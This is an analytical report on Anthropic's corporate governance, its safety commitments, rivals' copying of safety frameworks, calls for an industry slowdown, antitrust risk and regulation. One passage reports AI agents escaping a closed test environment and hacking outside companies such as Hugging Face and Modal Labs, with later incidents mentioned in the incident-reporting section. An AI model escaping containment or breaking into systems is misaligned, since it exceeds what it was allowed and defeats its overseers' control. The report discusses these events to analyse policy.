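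Public benefit law gives directors more freedom to be careful by requiring them to balance shareholders' financial interests against other aims. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, he said, they could have considered more than the price.

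The law is much less effective at forcing directors to be careful. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by Claude cannot use this law unless they own enough shares. Before Anthropic went public, shareholders needed to own at least 2% of the company between them to sue, a stake worth more than $19 billion at the May valuation. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares.

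A shareholder lawsuit over how Anthropic balances profit against its public benefit would be hard to win, because Delaware protects informed decisions by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome, unless no sensible person would approve them. A shareholder might also sue because Anthropic had given up too much profit. The company largely decides how to measure its public benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress towards five goals that it chose, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. Delaware also lets a company give up its public benefit status if the board and a majority of shareholders' votes approve, unless its charter requires more.

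### Who controls Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main attempt to give power to people who don't profit from its decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees must serve a purpose rather than the financial interests of particular beneficiaries. The trust could at first choose one of five directors, and this number was to grow to three as time passed or the company raised more money.

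The share sale changed the trust's power again. The table compares the board before the sale, which the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) describes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, with the arrangement that the Associated Press found in the S-1.

| Who chooses the director | Seats before the sale | Seats after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| Shareholders, with the founders holding most votes after the sale | 2 | 3 |
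| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |
| The trust, with the consent of a board committee | 0 | 1 |

The Associated Press reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. The trust still nominates a majority of directors, but the founders can probably block the seventh, who may have the deciding vote. Both the trust and outside investors therefore lost some power to the founders.

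The trustees also have limited power over the safety framework. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust could therefore advise against dropping the promise to pause but could not veto the change.

The rewrite did give the trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, one important veto. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, which is the argument it would be most tempted to use. Since April, the trust can also request an outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

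It is less clear who can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an earlier charter, concludes that the trust's special share lasts until the trust agrees to convert it. But AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust by another route, under terms that Anthropic had not published. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders can now do so with the employees' support. Employees get a special class of shares with votes only on certain matters. They may care about safety more than other shareholders do, but many of them have become very rich from the company's growth.

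The founders' controlling share is hard to remove. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock can't dilute it and that it disappears only after fewer than three founders have been left in their joint company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

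This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster growth, but it offers little protection if the founders want faster growth themselves. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away the 80% they have pledged, each would still have about $4 billion invested in Anthropic. The trustees have no such stake, but Gadinis notes that they can't make the company's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of directors.

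### Which promises last

Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms two days later. The same leaders had dropped one promise so they wouldn't fall behind and kept another at the risk of losing much of their business, so their sincerity can't explain the difference.

The military limits were easier to keep in some ways. The Pentagon asked a clear question and set a deadline, so everyone would have known if Anthropic had given in. By contrast, Anthropic's scientists could disagree for months about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon but could still train better models, whereas a long pause would have risked the frontier position it considers essential to its mission.

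Companies can abandon even clear promises. Google's ban on AI for weapons was fairly specific and lasted almost seven years, but Google removed it once its leaders no longer agreed with it. Google chose the timing, which is easier to defend than giving in to a public ultimatum. Anthropic had also agreed to drop most of its other military restrictions before the dispute became public.

Companies also keep many promises because they turn out to be affordable. Anthropic said it could implement its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company also met a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for such weaknesses and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders competing for rewards. The goal was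 not binding and Anthropic graded its own work, but the result is specific enough for others to question.

A promise that rules out particular sales or makes a product somewhat more expensive therefore has a fair chance of lasting. A promise to stop developing better models while competitors continue is much less likely to last, even though it may matter most if those models become dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026, but neither gave up its place at the frontier.

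## Do competitors follow, or does a safety-focused company only add to the race?

Anthropic now makes some of its promises conditional on what its rivals do, so those promises are worth more if the rivals become careful too. A practice can spread from one AI company to others if rivals copy it to attract the same customers and recruits, if the companies agree to adopt it, or if a government requires it of all of them.

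### What rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the best example of Amodei's "Race to the Top", because Anthropic published one first and its main competitors soon had their own.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework |
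| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta published a framework, and xAI a draft |

Amodei later pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such policies even though no federal law required them to, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

The order of events doesn't prove that the others copied Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the whole industry. In the autumn of 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit, and the Seoul promise also came out of a government-organised summit. Anthropic's example probably made such policies easier to write, but its rivals might have written something similar without it.

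The companies' safety frameworks are more alike than their behaviour. OpenAI seems to have adopted some of the practices these documents describe. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against biological weapons, OpenAI applied comparable ones to a new product. In 2026, OpenAI's framework contributed to the delay of Astra. xAI signed the Seoul promise and published a draft framework, but it reportedly had only a tiny safety team for most of 2025.

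Outside graders saw a similar divide. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, published a panel's grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or D−. No company got above a D for its plans to control far more powerful AI. Having a framework was therefore a poor guide to how careful the graders judged a company to be.

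Companies can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals six months after Anthropic had added a similar one.

### Calls to slow down together

A company loses little by publishing a framework even if no other company does, but it can lose customers by slowing down alone. Companies therefore want their rivals to slow down at the same time.

In 2026 many people in the industry began to ask openly for a slowdown in AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development".

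A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next, including some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI backed the effort as a company, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz).

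Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
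2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

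The Hugging Face breach, a frightening accident, may explain the agreement better than Anthropic's example does, although the speed of the response suggests influence. The breach had already changed what Altman was saying in public, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for the essay. The endorsements also required no sacrifice from the chief executives until somebody proposed how much each company should slow down.

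Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. In the two-company game, the companies double their profits by being careful together, and a court would want to know whether this left customers with worse or more expensive products. Safety may not be a good enough defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous work. But the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one.

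Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Sacks had a simpler answer. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarizes his advice as slowing down and no longer asking for anything in return. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A company that slows down by itself has no antitrust problem, but it becomes the careful company with a fast rival, which earns the least of anyone in the game.

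The agreements that companies did sign commit them to much less. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

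Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but Google, Meta, the United States and China were not. The Next Web reported that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore sign without changing its release schedule.

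### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded to the damage to the industry's reputation by starting a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the association had no effective penalties for those that broke them, and the programme had no outside certification before 2002.

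King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members kept their word by comparing their toxic emissions with those of non-members, using data that factories had to report to the US government. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that he and King controlled for plant size and product type. Members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

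*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the incentives behind this. A member shares in the industry's better reputation even if it leaves the work to others. The most polluting companies also have the most to gain from membership. Because membership was voluntary, part of the difference may reflect which companies joined rather than any effect of joining. One member, Georgia-Pacific, still considered the programme effective.

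King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The chemical association added outside certification. The White House accord improves on early Responsible Care by providing for audits from the start, but it has no penalty for a company that fails one.

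King and Lenox could do their study only because the government already collected emissions data from members and non-members. Nobody has comparable data on AI companies' failures, so a similar study of the accord would have to rely largely on what the signers chose to disclose.

### Turning a voluntary cost into a shared one

In the two-company game, a large enough penalty for going fast makes caution the better choice for both companies. A law can therefore protect a careful company from being undercut, even if it only requires what that company already does.

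California's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework partly works this way. It covers companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers of such models must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Meta and xAI now have to pay for practices they could previously have dropped. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws requiring safety frameworks. The other two are New York and Illinois (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries are moving towards similar rules but still disagree on key definitions and on which companies to cover.

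The EU's AI Act covers more safety work than California's law. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is more than the estimated $1.6 billion cost of a six-week delay. California's maximum fine is trivial by comparison. But a $2 billion fine would deter a company from skipping a $1.6 billion precaution only if the company thought the fine was at least 80% likely.

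Vague definitions can make incident reporting much less likely. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU about the Medicare breach. The act defines a serious incident largely by the harm that results, so an AI agent's break-in that causes little damage may not count, even though it shows that the company's controls have failed.

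### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what Amodei wants from Congress instead. The last column of this table is an estimate of whom each rule would affect most.

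| Proposal | What it would involve | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | One for every new frontier model that a company trains or uses internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small frontier companies |
| Mandatory testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block releases and training | Small companies for the cost, leaders for the power to block |
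| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access an employee has | Small companies for the cost, secretive ones for the access |
| A waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Leaders, including Anthropic |
| A limit on the pace of progress | A cap on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Depends on the design |

Sacks replied that this was obvious "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance costs are fixed and big companies can absorb them. He is right about the arithmetic. A compliance cost of $30 million a year would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate but 30% of the revenue of a startup earning $100 million.

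Sacks was also worried about the many small custom models that businesses use, but Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and a law with thresholds like California's would not apply to most of those businesses. It would most burden a small company trying to build its own frontier model, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue to pay for compliance. Exempting small models also has a drawback, because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

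The waiting period is hard to explain as an attack on small rivals, because it would delay whichever company had the strongest new model, including Anthropic. A limit on pace could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on what it capped. A cap on how capable any model could be at a given date would let rivals catch up while Anthropic waited. A cap on how fast each company could improve would protect Anthropic's lead, because the followers could never catch up.

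Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is awkward for both sides of this argument. Hashim compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer and its users. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim says its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

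A company that wanted to drive out small rivals with paperwork would have asked for stricter rules. The draft therefore counts against Sacks's version of the charge, but it supports the charge that Anthropic was seeking a law that would place only light requirements on it. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. Anthropic had reason for that fear, since Commerce had forced two Anthropic models offline in June, and ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

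Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft AI safety bill by saying that it put older proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thinks it misses what was wrong with circulating the draft at all. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

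Amodei's November proposals are tougher, particularly because they would let the government block training as well as releases, but they appear in an essay and bind nobody. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton reports that they plan to regulate AI, though one political scientist expects Trump to veto anything they pass. The wording that Anthropic's lobbyists support in negotiations over those bills will be better evidence of what the company wants than either document.

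### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Rivals that copy Anthropic's safety practices also have to compete with its products. When programmers switch from a rival's product to Claude Code, the rival has a reason to build a better coding model quickly. Anthropic's success also brings money into the industry. Its spending commitments of about $895 billion help pay for data centres and chips, and investors who see its growth may put more into its competitors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

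Anthropic replies that powerful AI is "coming regardless", so the only choice is who builds it. Some history supports this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic released the first Claude, and if Anthropic's founders hadn't started the company, they might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models. When chips are scarce, other buyers will take most of those that Anthropic doesn't. This is less true over several years, because suppliers build more capacity when they have more orders.

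But even if others would have built these models "regardless", they might have built them later. Amodei himself argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If competition from Anthropic has brought those capabilities a year closer, the same argument counts against the company. He would presumably reply that extra time was less valuable early on. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. On that view, speeding up the race did little harm in 2023 but does a lot in 2026.

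Some invented figures illustrate the tradeoff between benefit and harm. Suppose that without a careful company in the race, the first critically capable AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a careful company joins, it has a one-in-four chance of building that AI first, and its AI has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

| Chance of disaster if a rival gets there first | Overall chance of disaster |
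|---|---|
| 18%, because rivals copy its precautions | 16% |
| 20%, because rivals don't react | 17.5% |
| 22%, because rivals hurry a little | 19% |
| 24%, because rivals hurry more | 20.5% |

The careful company makes the world safer unless it raises its rivals' risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points. If its own AI had a 15% chance of causing a disaster, the limit would be about 1.7 points.

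Anthropic's two main arguments are in tension. The first is that rivals would have built the same models at the same speed without it, which suggests that they pay too little attention to Anthropic to copy its safety practices. The second is that they do copy those practices, but if they watch it that closely, they probably also respond to its product launches. For both arguments to hold, rivals must react strongly to Anthropic's precautions and weakly to its products. That is possible, because a safety technique is often easy to copy and OpenAI and Google already had plenty of reasons to race. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he does not estimate by how much.

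Rivals' internal records could help settle this. They might show whether OpenAI and Google started work on their frameworks because of Anthropic or because governments had asked. They might also show whether either company moved up a launch or shortened a test after a new Claude model came out. The antitrust suit could make some of these records public if it gets far enough. Investment data could show whether Anthropic's funding reduced what other AI companies raised or added to the total.

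In early 2027, outsiders will also be able to see how competitors respond to Anthropic's delay. If OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI postpone their own training runs or, before any law requires it, give evaluators the same access Anthropic has, the case for Anthropic's influence will be much stronger. If they use the six weeks to get ahead, that will strengthen Anthropic's evidence that others would have built the models anyway, but weaken its evidence that they follow its example.
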